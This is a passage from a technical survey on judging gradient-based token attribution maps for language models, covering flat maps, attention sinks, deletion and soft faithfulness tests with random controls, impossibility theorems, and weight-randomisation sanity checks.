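When the target score is saturated, its gradient can be so small that numerical errors make up most of it. Dividing the scores by their total then enlarges the errors along with the signal. For example, if three tokens should score 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05, and errors add 0.001 to each, the rescaled shares are 83%, 8% and 8%. If saturation makes the true scores a thousand times smaller and the errors stay the same, the shares become 42%, 29% and 29%. The normalized entropy, which is 1 for a uniform map, rises from 0.52 to 0.99.

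Rounding can cause errors like this when a small gradient is the difference between two larger numbers, as in the log-probability gradient. In the bfloat16 format, values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart. If the software computes softmax in this format, it stores a probability of 0.999 as exactly 1, and the factor $1 - p$ in the gradient becomes zero. The problem is visible in the total before rescaling, and repeating the calculation with 32-bit numbers may fix it.

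### Mixing between positions in deep networks

Self-attention blends information between positions, and a deep network does this many times. As a simple model, let every layer replace each of ten vectors with 80% of itself plus 20% of the average of all ten. A linear target score then reads the final vector at one position. The weights of the original tokens in that vector are:

| Layers | Token at that position | Each other token | Ratio |
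|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 41 |
| 6 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 4.6 |
| 12 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 1.7 |
| 24 | 0.104 | 0.100 | 1.05 |

After 24 layers, the gradient norms of all ten tokens are within 5% of each other, whatever the words are. The flat map is accurate, because a small change to any token's embedding would move the score by about the same amount. Input × gradient can still separate the tokens because it also depends on the embeddings themselves.

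Trained models mix information between tokens more selectively than this. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that large models learn to limit mixing by directing attention to the start token, a marker at the beginning of the sequence. They measure mixing by how strongly a small change to one token's input vector affects another position's vector in a later layer. This is the same kind of derivative as a gradient norm. When they changed one word in Gemma 7B's input, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the network without the start token than with it.

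Evidence from translation models is consistent with deeper networks producing more uniform maps. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) compared Marian-MT, with six encoder and six decoder layers, to mBART, with twelve of each. Gradient maps at the embeddings had higher entropy in mBART. They suggest that gradients become less sharp as they pass back through more layers. But mBART also has about eight times as many parameters and covers many languages, so the comparison does not isolate depth.

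Multiplying gradients by the vectors of the last encoder layer, instead of the embeddings, gave maps with lower entropy. But by that layer, a position no longer represents a single word. In text classifiers, Meister and colleagues measured how widely the influence on each internal vector was spread over the input words. The average entropy was between 0.48 and 0.76 for ordinary Transformers on three datasets, and between 0.46 and 0.72 when they forced attention to be sparse. A sharp map over internal vectors can therefore correspond to a much broader set of words.

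### When the first token takes most of the credit

A map can also look flat because one token's score is so large that all the others look alike. That token is usually the start token, which acts as an attention sink. Barbero and colleagues found that it received almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B. Gradient methods can also assign it a high score, as in the OLMoE experiment in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*.

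Suppose the start token scores 60, one decisive word scores 6, and 19 other words score 1 each.

| | Start token included | Start token left out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the start token | 71% | – |
| Share of the decisive word | 7% | 24% |
| Share of each other word | 1.2% | 4% |
| Normalised entropy | 0.47 | 0.93 |

When the start token is included, the colour scale runs from 0 to 60 and the decisive word looks almost the same as the other words, even though the low entropy suggests a sharp map. Removing the start token makes the decisive word easy to see, although the entropy is then high.

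*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the sink forms at the first position whether or not that position holds a special marker. The vectors that other positions read from it are unusually small, so attending to it adds little. Barbero and colleagues describe an attention head in Gemma that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token, which has almost no effect. The gradient at the start token can still be large, probably because a small change there could shift attention onto real words in many heads at once.

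Deleting the start token from the input is a poor remedy because it changes how the model mixes information and may not remove the sink. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that models without a start marker also form a sink at the first position. It is safer to leave the token in the input, omit it from the displayed map and state its share of the attribution separately.

Omitting the first token's score could hide a real effect. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, cites an analysis in which the sink encodes global information that affects the output. But in a decoder-only model, the first position can attend only to itself, so its internal vectors are identical for every prompt that begins with the same marker. The marker may influence answers in general, but it cannot explain why two such prompts led to different answers. If the first token is an ordinary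 word, its score reflects both its meaning and its role as a sink.

This argument does not apply to encoders, where every position can attend to the whole source. In mBART, Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that attention gave the most weight to the last source token for every output token. The attention maps therefore had low entropy without being informative. When they added these maps to the attention of a smaller German–English model, its BLEU score fell by 1.1 points. Maps from Value Zeroing, which blanks one token's content at a time and measures the effect, raised it by 17.3 points.

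### How rescaling changes the contrast

Software often rescales a map before displaying it. Dividing each score by the total keeps the ratios between scores. Min–max rescaling sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, and softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials.

| Original scores | Divided by total | Min–max | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 |
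| 8, 1, 1 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 |

Min–max scaling makes an almost uniform map look as sharp as a peaked one. Applied to the noisy gradient norms above, it would stretch the gap between 2.77 and 2.95 across most of the colour scale and magnify the chance differences between the other tokens.

Softmax can sharpen or flatten a map, depending on the scale of the scores. It severely flattens scores that already add up to one. If one of 100 tokens has half the credit, softmax reduces its share to 1.6%, while the others have about 1% each. Raw attention scores can be large enough that softmax sharpens the map instead. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, replaced softmax with min–max in their method, Grad-ELLM, because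 softmax made the maps too peaked. Entropy calculated after softmax or min–max partly reflects the rescaling, so a published entropy value needs to come with the rescaling formula.

### Published measurements

There are few figures for generated text, and the most useful one is indirect. Huang and Chan had Llama-3.1-8B classify film reviews with a single word, "Positive" or "Negative". One of their tests keeps each input token with a probability equal to its attribution score, so the expected number of tokens kept is the sum of the scores.

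| Method | Tokens kept on average |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 |
| Gradient norm | 21 |
| Input × gradient | 19 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 |

If the random scores averaged 0.5, the inputs had about 160 tokens and the gradient norms averaged about 0.13. With a top score of 1, the largest gradient norm would be about eight times the mean, compared with twice the mean for random scores. This is some evidence that gradient maps in decoder-only models are not always flat, at least for one output token.

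This evidence is weaker than it looks because a start token with a score of 1 and 159 other tokens with about 0.126 each would give the same total. The scores must also have been rescaled, since Inseq's default scores add up to one and would keep only one token on average. If the rescaling was min–max, it removed any noise that all the tokens shared.

*How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (Lu, Schuff and Gurevych, 2023) provides the closest evidence for T5-type models. It reports gradient norms of the output token's logit in T5 and Flan-T5 with 770 million parameters, and in two decoder-only models with 6 billion. Instruction tokens consistently had higher average scores than tokens in the text the model had to judge. The maps were therefore not perfectly uniform, but it is hard to tell from group averages how evenly the scores were spread within each group.

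Nourbakhsh and colleagues measured entropy for translation models, but they present it in charts and discuss only how the methods rank. Attention and Value Zeroing gave sharper maps than gradients at the embeddings. There appear to be no published entropies or top-$k$ shares for gradient maps in T5-type models, or for maps summed over a whole answer in decoder-only models. It is therefore unknown how often such maps are nearly uniform.

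### Telling an artefact from a real dependence

The simplest check is to look at each output token's map before summing the maps. If the separate maps are sharp but their sum is flat, the model used different parts of the prompt for different output tokens, and the separate maps are more useful than the sum.

If the separate maps are also flat, the next step is to change the target score, for example from a raw logit to the difference between that logit and the logit of a plausible alternative word. Replacing the gradient norm with a signed dot product tests whether the norm caused the flatness. If the map sharpens after any of these changes, the original was flat because of how it was calculated, though the new map measures something slightly different.

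When a map stays flat, researchers can test the model directly by replacing each prompt token in turn and measuring how much the output token's log-probability changes. Many moderate changes suggest that the model used many tokens, while one large change contradicts the flat map. Replacing groups of tokens as well helps detect redundant clues, which single replacements can miss. The choice of replacement token also matters. In one of their tests, Liu and colleagues used padding tokens and avoided start and end markers, because those can act as attention sinks.

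The planted-token check tests an attribution method on a case where the correct attribution is known. For example, someone inserts "The access code is 7" in the middle of a long passage, asks the model for the code, and computes the map for the answer "7". The digit in the passage should score far higher than any other token. If it doesn't, the method or its settings flatten maps, and a flat map for any other output with the same settings is weak evidence that the output depends on many tokens. If the digit does stand out, a flat map on real text is more likely to reflect such a broad dependence. Repeating the check with the sentence in several places shows whether its position affects the result.

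Lu and colleagues included the correct answer in some of their prompts, as in "The answer is 0." Most of the models they tested succeeded, but both Flan-T5 models failed, and the larger one tended to write the answer in words instead of giving the number. A map for such an answer need not highlight the "0". Before trusting the result, one has to change the 0 in the prompt to 4 and see whether the answer changes too.

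Copying a digit is also an easy task, so a method that passes may miss subtler dependences. The result for one output token does not carry over to a whole answer. Suppose a planted token gets 90% of the credit for one of 200 output tokens, while the other 199 maps are uniform over a prompt of 100 tokens. Summing all 200 maps gives the planted token 1.4% of the total credit and every other prompt token about 1%.

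## Do the scores beat a random ranking?

The planted-token check works because someone wrote the decisive word into the prompt and knows where it is. For ordinary text, nobody knows the correct attribution map, so researchers test a map indirectly by changing the tokens it ranks highest and measuring how much the output changes. Almost any change to a prompt affects the output somewhat, so the test needs a control, usually a random ranking of the same tokens.

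### Deletion and insertion

For one generated token, the deletion test has five steps:

1. Let the model generate its answer, then score and rank the eligible tokens.
2. Delete the highest-ranked token, keep everything else in place, and compute the target score of the original output token again.
3. Delete the next token in the ranking as well, and continue, recording the target score each time.
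4. Do the same with random orderings of the same tokens.
5. Average the recorded scores for each ordering and compare the averages.

Suppose a model completes "The capital of Japan is" with "Tokyo" at a probability of 0.90. An attribution map ranks "Japan" first, "capital" second and "is" third, while a random ranking begins with "of", "The" and "Japan".

| Tokens deleted | Probability of "Tokyo", map's order | Probability of "Tokyo", random order |
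|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.04 | 0.60 |

The map beats this random ordering by 0.56. The insertion test instead starts with all the eligible tokens blanked out and restores them from the highest-ranked down, so the probability recovers quickly if the map is good.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* adds that a test on generated text should change only the eligible tokens, keep fixed whatever was fixed when the map was computed, and measure the same target score. For a map of a whole answer, the tester changes the prompt and re-scores the original answer. If the model wrote a new answer, the test would also include the prompt's effect on later words through changes to earlier ones, which a gradient with a fixed prefix leaves out.

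Both tests handle redundant clues poorly, because deleting only one of them changes nothing, even if the map correctly ranked it first. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) therefore recomputes the map after each round of masking, so that the second clue can move up the ranking once the first is gone. The paper counts a method as faithful only if masking the tokens it ranks highest lowers performance more than masking random tokens does.

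### What a fair random ranking requires

The test must change the same number of tokens for the attribution ranking and the random ranking, because deleting ten tokens usually does more damage than deleting five. Both rankings must also cover the same set of tokens. If only the attribution ranking includes the start token, it may score better because deleting that token removes an attention sink, which can disrupt the model whatever the prompt is about.

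One random ordering per prompt is too few. If only one of 20 tokens matters and the test deletes five, that token is among the five in a quarter of random orderings. The result for each ordering is either the full drop or no drop. Averaging over five orderings reduces the standard deviation from 0.43 to 0.19 of the full drop, and averaging over many prompts reduces it further.

The gap also needs a confidence interval, computed by resampling whole prompts. Resampling single output tokens would make the interval too narrow, because tokens from one answer share a prompt and tend to succeed or fail together.

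A positional control ranks tokens by position alone, for example from last to first. Language models often depend heavily on the most recent words, and the opening of a news article usually contains its main facts. A map that favoured those positions could easily beat a random ranking without distinguishing between the words there. None of the studies below reports a positional control. Even if a map beat both the random and positional rankings, a comparison with a randomised model would still be needed to test whether the map depends on the model's training.

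### Unnatural inputs

Deletion produces text unlike anything the model saw in training. A large drop may then reflect the model's difficulty with broken sentences rather than its reliance on the deleted words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often this happens with two versions of Gemma-2b, a small decoder-only model. They had fine-tuned one on the task, and the other was tuned to follow instructions in general.

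An altered text counted as unnatural if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original texts. The table shows the percentage of altered film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset that were unnatural, averaged over changes to between 10% and 50% of the tokens.

| How the top-ranked tokens were changed | Fine-tuned, gradient norm | Instruction-tuned, gradient norm | Instruction-tuned, Integrated Gradients |
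|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by Pythia-1.4B | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Rewritten by GPT-J-6B | 0.7 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| Deleted | 0.3 | 19.9 | 77.4 |
| Replaced by an unknown-word marker | 0.6 | 97.5 | 99.3 |
| Replaced by a mask marker | 0.0 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| Hidden from attention | 0.1 | 80.9 | 65.8 |

Replacing tokens with mask markers made almost every text unnatural for the instruction-tuned model. The effect on the fine-tuned model was small, but this does not make the texts natural, because a sentence full of mask markers is equally odd for both models. To explain the difference, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite research showing that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to changes in style.

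The deletion row also shows that removing the tokens with the highest gradient norm made 20% of texts unnatural, compared with 77% for Integrated Gradients and 84% for input × gradient. A deletion test on this model would therefore compare the methods on inputs of very different quality. Consistent with this, the ranking of the attribution methods for the instruction-tuned model depended strongly on how tokens were replaced, unless a language model rewrote them.

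### Rewriting words until the prediction flips

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh test attribution methods by rewriting the tokens that each method ranks highest. They trained a second language model, the editor, to restore texts with 5–50% of their tokens masked, given each text's label. In the test, the attribution method ranks tokens by how much they led Gemma-2b to choose its label over the runner-up. They mask the top 10% of tokens, and the editor fills the gaps with words that suit the runner-up label. If Gemma-2b's prediction does not flip, they mask 20%, then 30%, and so on up to 50%. A method does well if few tokens have to change to flip the prediction.

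The table gives the percentage of tokens masked, averaged over 200 texts per dataset, with Pythia-1.4B as the editor. IMDB contains longer film reviews, and AG-News contains news items on four topics. The gradient norm here is the sum of absolute values.

| Model and dataset | Gradient norm | Input × gradient | Integrated Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, SST-2 | 33.5 | 40.5 | 45.7 | 44.6 |
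| Fine-tuned, IMDB | 29.1 | 36.1 | 43.3 | 43.8 |
| Fine-tuned, AG-News | 42.9 | 43.1 | 43.8 | 44.0 |
| Instruction-tuned, SST-2 | 41.4 | 42.9 | 44.7 | 44.8 |
| Instruction-tuned, IMDB | 42.1 | 41.2 | 43.4 | 45.4 |
| Instruction-tuned, AG-News | 46.6 | 45.8 | 45.7 | 44.9 |

The gradient norm clearly beat the random ranking on film reviews with the fine-tuned model. Its lead shrank with the instruction-tuned model, and on AG-News the random ranking did slightly better than all three gradient methods. Integrated Gradients was close to random nearly everywhere.

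The 50% cap hides part of the difference, because a text that never flips counts as 50%. For the fine-tuned model on SST-2, the editor flipped 67.5% of texts with the gradient norm, 22.5% with the random ranking and 18.5% with Integrated Gradients. These figures imply that the texts that flipped needed about 26% of their tokens changed with either the gradient norm or the random ranking, and 27% with Integrated Gradients, so almost all of the gap comes from how many texts flipped. With 200 texts, chance error is roughly 8 points either way. The 4-point difference between Integrated Gradients and the random ranking is well within that range, and the gradient norm's 45-point lead over the random ranking is far outside it.

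The poor result for Integrated Gradients has at least two possible causes besides the method itself. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five integration steps, which can miss much of the change in a saturated model. They also computed a separate map for each of the two labels, rescaled each map to a length of 1, and subtracted one from the other. Without the rescaling, the subtraction would give the correct map for the difference between the two scores. With it, both maps count equally even if one has much smaller values. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by altering the input many times, went through the same rescaling and also came out close to random.

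The test may also favor the gradient norm because it measures where new words would change the prediction, which is close to what a sensitivity score measures. Integrated Gradients instead estimates how much the existing words contributed. An editor that can write "terrible" into a gap may flip a review's predicted label whether or not the original word contributed to it. Every output was a classification label, so the experiment did not involve a generated prefix or a sum over output tokens.

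### Soft tests

Deletion uses only the order of the scores, so a map with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gets the same result as one with 0.51 and 0.49. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) proposed tests that use the scores themselves. They scale each token's score to between 0 and 1 and use it as a probability. Soft sufficiency keeps each coordinate of the token's embedding with that probability and sets the rest to zero. Soft comprehensiveness sets each coordinate to zero with that probability. A good map should preserve the prediction in soft sufficiency and damage it in soft comprehensiveness.

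Zhao and Aletras also checked how often a real attribution map scores better than a random one on each test. They ran this check on classifiers, using four datasets and five attribution methods.

| Test | Share of comparisons that the real map won |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, whole tokens | 0.394 |
| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency, whole tokens | 0.349 |
| Soft sufficiency | 0.462 |

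Choosing at random would give 0.5. Some of the shortfall may come from ties, which count against the real map and can arise because the formulas set negative changes to zero. Even so, the best test rated the real map above the random one only slightly more than half the time. Zhao and Aletras treat a higher share as a sign of a better test because they assume that real maps are more faithful than random ones. If some of the real maps were no better than random, a good test should have scored close to 0.5 on them.

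Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted the soft tests to generated text. The probability of one exact word can collapse after almost any change to the input, so they compare the model's whole distribution over the vocabulary before and after. They use the Hellinger distance:

$$H(p, q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_v \left(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{q_v}\right)^2}$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no words. Let $H_0$ be the distance after zeroing the whole input, $H_{\text{keep}}$ the distance when tokens survive according to their scores, and $H_{\text{remove}}$ the distance when they disappear according to their scores. The two results are

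$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\, H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

Soft-NS stands for normalised soft sufficiency and Soft-NC for normalised soft comprehensiveness. Higher is better for both.

### ReAGent and its random control

Zhao and Shan's attribution method, also called ReAGent, uses no gradients. It repeatedly replaces about 30% of the tokens with suggestions from RoBERTa, a masked language model, and raises the scores of the replaced tokens if the output token becomes less probable. Zhao and Shan compared it with seven other methods on six GPT and OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

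In one dataset, LongRA, the model predicts a single word that depends on an earlier one, as "Tokyo" depends on "Japan", with an irrelevant sentence in between. In the other two, it writes longer text, either an answer to a question about a story (TellMeWhy) or the continuation of a biography (WikiBio). For longer outputs, Zhao and Shan ran the tests at every fifth token and averaged the results. The table shows the logarithm of the ratio of each score to the score of random attributions, so 0 means no better than random.

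| Method | Soft-NC: LongRA | TellMeWhy | WikiBio | Soft-NS: LongRA | TellMeWhy | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 1.42 | 1.46 | 0.49 | 0.03 | −0.22 | −0.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.87 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| ReAGent | 5.40 | 4.50 | 1.98 | 1.14 | 1.02 | 1.09 |

These averages hide large differences between models. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the significance tests give this picture:

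| Method | Test | Better than random | No significant difference | Worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | Soft-NC | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| Input × gradient | Soft-NS | 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | Soft-NC | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | Soft-NS | 5 | 13 | 0 |
| ReAGent | Both | 36 | 0 | 0 |

Removing tokens according to the gradient maps usually damaged the prediction more than removing them at random, but keeping tokens according to the maps rarely preserved it better than keeping random ones. ReAGent beat random in every comparison. It scores tokens by replacing them and measuring how the prediction changes, which is similar to how the tests work.

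In a separate experiment on LongRA with a small GPT-2 model, Zhao and Shan found that the top-ranked tokens included the word that the answer depended on in 99% of cases for Integrated Gradients, 93% for ReAGent and 47% for input × gradient. But the top-ranked tokens avoided the irrelevant sentence in only 50% of cases for Integrated Gradients, compared with 71% for ReAGent. The experiment did not include a random ranking for comparison.

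### Why larger scores won

In 2026 Huang and Chan found a flaw in the soft tests that makes these comparisons hard to trust. The scores determine both how much of the input survives and which tokens survive. A map with larger scores keeps more of the input in soft sufficiency and removes more of it in soft comprehensiveness, and both effects improve its results.

The flaw is clearest when a map gives every token a score of 1. Soft sufficiency then keeps the whole input, so $H_{\text{keep}} = 0$ and Soft-NS is 1, the highest possible value. Soft comprehensiveness removes the whole input, so $H_{\text{remove}} = H_0$ and Soft-NC is also 1. The map does extremely well on both tests even though all its scores are equal and so provide no ranking. *Noiser* (2025) ranks methods by the sum of Soft-NS and Soft-NC, which adds their biases together.

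In Huang and Chan's experiment on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores reached a Soft-NS of 0.132, compared with 0.087 for the gradient norm, 0.086 for input × gradient and 0.089 for Integrated Gradients. The random scores did better because they kept about four times as many tokens.

The corrected versions, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, first bring every map to the same average score π. They raise each score to a power α, chosen so that

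$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.01 and 0.01 have an average of 0.27. If π is 0.4, α has to be 0.5, and the scores become 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The order stays the same, and every method, including the random control, now keeps the same expected number of tokens. Huang and Chan repeated the tests for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random perturbations each, and reported the area under the resulting curve.

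### Results with the corrected tests

Huang and Chan also introduced Grad-ELLM, a method that combines gradients with attention. At a given layer, it scores token $i$ as

$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_c w_c \lambda_i v_{ic}\right)$$

Here $v_{ic}$ is coordinate $c$ of the token's value vector. The weight $w_c$ is the gradient of the output logit with respect to coordinate $c$ of the attention output, and $\lambda_i$ measures how well the token's key matches the current position's query. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and the method sums the scores across several layers.

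The table gives averages over three classification datasets and the two generation datasets that Zhao and Shan used. The "small models" columns average the results for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

| Method | π-Soft-NS, small models | π-Soft-NS, Llama 70B | π-Soft-NC, small models | π-Soft-NC, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Gradient norm | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
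| Input × gradient | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.42 |

With the amount of text held constant, the gradient methods clearly beat random scores on sufficiency, whereas they lost or tied in the older test. This also holds for each of the two generation datasets. On comprehensiveness, the advantage is small or absent. In one of the two small models, random scores beat all the other methods on SST-2.

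The averages don't show how weak the methods are on the highest-ranked tokens. On SST-2, most methods beat random scores on π-Soft-NS only when the test kept about 50% to 65% of the tokens, and some beat them on π-Soft-NC only when π was at least 0.6. The advantage over chance disappears for the five or ten highest tokens, which are the ones readers of an attribution map usually look at. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether the methods rank these tokens badly or the model needs more context to do the task.

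Grad-ELLM's lead on comprehensiveness also calls for some caution. For one of the small models, the lead depends on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions on which π-Soft-NC values reached 2.4. Without BoolQ, plain attention and Value Zeroing both score higher than Grad-ELLM. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers separately for each dataset and model, trying up to five values and keeping the one that scored best, while the competing methods mostly ran with default settings.

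They ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests too, in steps of 5% of the tokens, measuring how often the predicted label flipped. More flips are better in deletion, and fewer are better in insertion. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Deletion: IMDb | SST-2 | BoolQ | Insertion: IMDb | SST-2 | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.177 | 0.287 | 0.229 | 0.172 | 0.258 | 0.209 |
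| Gradient norm | 0.168 | 0.274 | 0.296 | 0.136 | 0.222 | 0.100 |
| Input × gradient | 0.193 | 0.306 | 0.296 | 0.129 | 0.202 | 0.101 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.169 | 0.282 | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.217 | 0.114 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.215 | 0.325 | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.216 | 0.174 |

Every method beat the random ranking in insertion. In deletion, the gradient norm and Integrated Gradients did slightly worse than random on both sets of film reviews, though without confidence intervals these small gaps could be due to chance. Insertion and deletion may differ because reviewers often state their verdict several times, so deleting a few strong words leaves others in place, while inserting one can be enough to restore the label.

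After a deletion, the model can also shift its attention to the remaining input, and a gradient computed at the original input does not account for that shift. Huang and Chan tested this by reusing the attention weights from the unaltered input. The random control then averaged 0.47 on π-Soft-NC for Llama-3.1-8B, while the three basic gradient methods scored 0.51 to 0.52. On Mistral-7B, Integrated Gradients still matched random scores almost exactly.

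### Short factual answers

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Giang Nguyen tested Integrated Gradients on answers generated by OLMoE-1B-7B instead of on labels. The method's rankings beat random rankings on 91% of output tokens in deletion and 78% in insertion, compared with about half for a ranking with no information. The tests covered 12 positions and compared each ranking with five random orders.

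This is the strongest result for a gradient method in this section, even though Integrated Gradients often failed the completeness check on this model. The size of that failure was only weakly related to the results of either test.

The 91% win rate does not measure how large the gaps were, and the output tokens are not independent because the answers came from 120 questions. The test could also delete words from the generated prefix. Much of the attribution went to this prefix and to the marker that opens the sequence, and deleting either could damage the prediction of almost any next word. A control that always deleted the opening marker and the most recent words first would show how much of the win rate comes from position.

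### When a complete method can only guess

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for some questions, maps from Integrated Gradients can be no more informative than guesses. These questions concern the effect of changing one input slightly from its real value, such as whether increasing it would raise or lower the output, or whether the output reacts to it at all.

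Two models can get the same score even when a small change in the input moves their outputs in opposite directions. Suppose the reference input is 0 and the real input is 1. Model A computes $f(x) = x$. Model B rises with a slope of 2 until $x = 0.75$, where it reaches 1.5, then falls with a slope of −2 and is back at 1 when $x = 1$. Both outputs change by 1 between the reference and the real input, so by completeness, the score is 1 for both models. But a small increase in $x$ from 1 raises the output of model A and lowers that of model B, as the plain gradients of 1 and −2 show.

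The theorem extends this to many inputs under the following conditions:

- The method is complete, and it is linear in a specific sense: if the model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function.
- The reference value of the input lies outside the range of small changes that the user cares about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can.
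- The user decides from the map alone, and the decision rule has to work for every model in the class.

Under these conditions, any rule satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

For a rule meant to detect whether the output reacts to an input, sensitivity is the worst-case probability of detecting a reaction when there is one, and specificity is the worst-case probability of correctly reporting none. A coin flip gives 0.5 for each, which reaches the limit for methods that are complete and linear. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, have both properties.

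This theorem describes the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did much better on some of the tabular data but were also close to guessing on images. None of the experiments used language models.

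The theorem does not contradict the deletion results for OLMoE, because Integrated Gradients can be informative about removing a word even when it is uninformative about replacing that word with a similar one. In the example above, setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output of both models by exactly 1, which matches the score. But the theorem gives no assurance that the scores can show how the answer would change if, for example, the prompt said "Korea" instead of "Japan".

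The theorem does not apply to many maps of generated text because they are not complete. These include the gradient norm, input × gradient, and Integrated Gradients after Inseq's default rescaling. Nguyen points out that it also does not apply to Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, whose scores do not add up to the required total. A method the theorem does not cover may still be unreliable.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by running it on many altered inputs. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a reaction more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too steeply. Testing particular words takes far fewer runs. For example, trying 20 alternatives for each of ten prompt words takes 200 runs and no gradients, and each run gives the exact change in the original answer's log-probability for that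 replacement.

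## Does the map depend on what the model learned?

An attribution map can beat a random ranking even when part of the model is untrained. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) gave the final layers of trained text classifiers random weights, then removed tokens in order of attribution until the predicted label changed. Every attribution method they tried needed fewer removals than a random ranking, and on one set of film reviews KernelSHAP needed about half as many. Some tokens affect a network's output more than others whatever its weights are. To test whether a map reflects training, researchers therefore change the model and keep the input the same.

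### Two ways to remove what a model learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests. The weight-randomisation test replaces trained weights with random ones, computes a new map for the same input, and compares it with the original. It has three versions:

- **Full:** every layer gets random weights at once.
- **Cascading:** the output layer gets random weights first, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the input, with a new map at each stage.
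- **Independent:** one layer at a time gets random weights while the others keep their trained ones.

In the label-randomisation test, researchers train a second model of the same architecture on the same inputs with shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained such models until they predicted the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images, which is possible only by memorising them. On new images, these models did no better than guessing.

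If a map barely changes under either test, it must come from the architecture or the input, because the two models have little else in common. Such a map is useless for debugging a trained model. A map that does change passes, but passing proves much less, since a random-number generator seeded with the model's weights would pass both tests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls both tests necessary but not sufficient.

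The result also depends on how one measures similarity. Adebayo and colleagues used Spearman rank correlation, on both signed and absolute values, and two image measures. One, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of two maps, and the other compares the directions of local edges. For text, later studies used the overlap between the highest-ranked tokens and cosine similarity, which is 1 for proportional maps and 0 for unrelated ones.

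Whether the comparison keeps the signs can decide the outcome, as these invented scores show:

| Token | Trained model | Randomised model |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | −3 |
| B | −3 | −4 |
| C | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| D | −0.1 | +0.2 |

With signs, the cosine similarity is 0. Without them it is 0.96, because A and B have large scores in both models.

### From images to text

In the original image experiments, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the weights did. The maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps to the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without any model.

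With Integrated Gradients and input × gradient, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the unsigned maps stayed similar to the originals. But the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. Both methods multiply by the input, so in a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel scores zero whatever the weights are.

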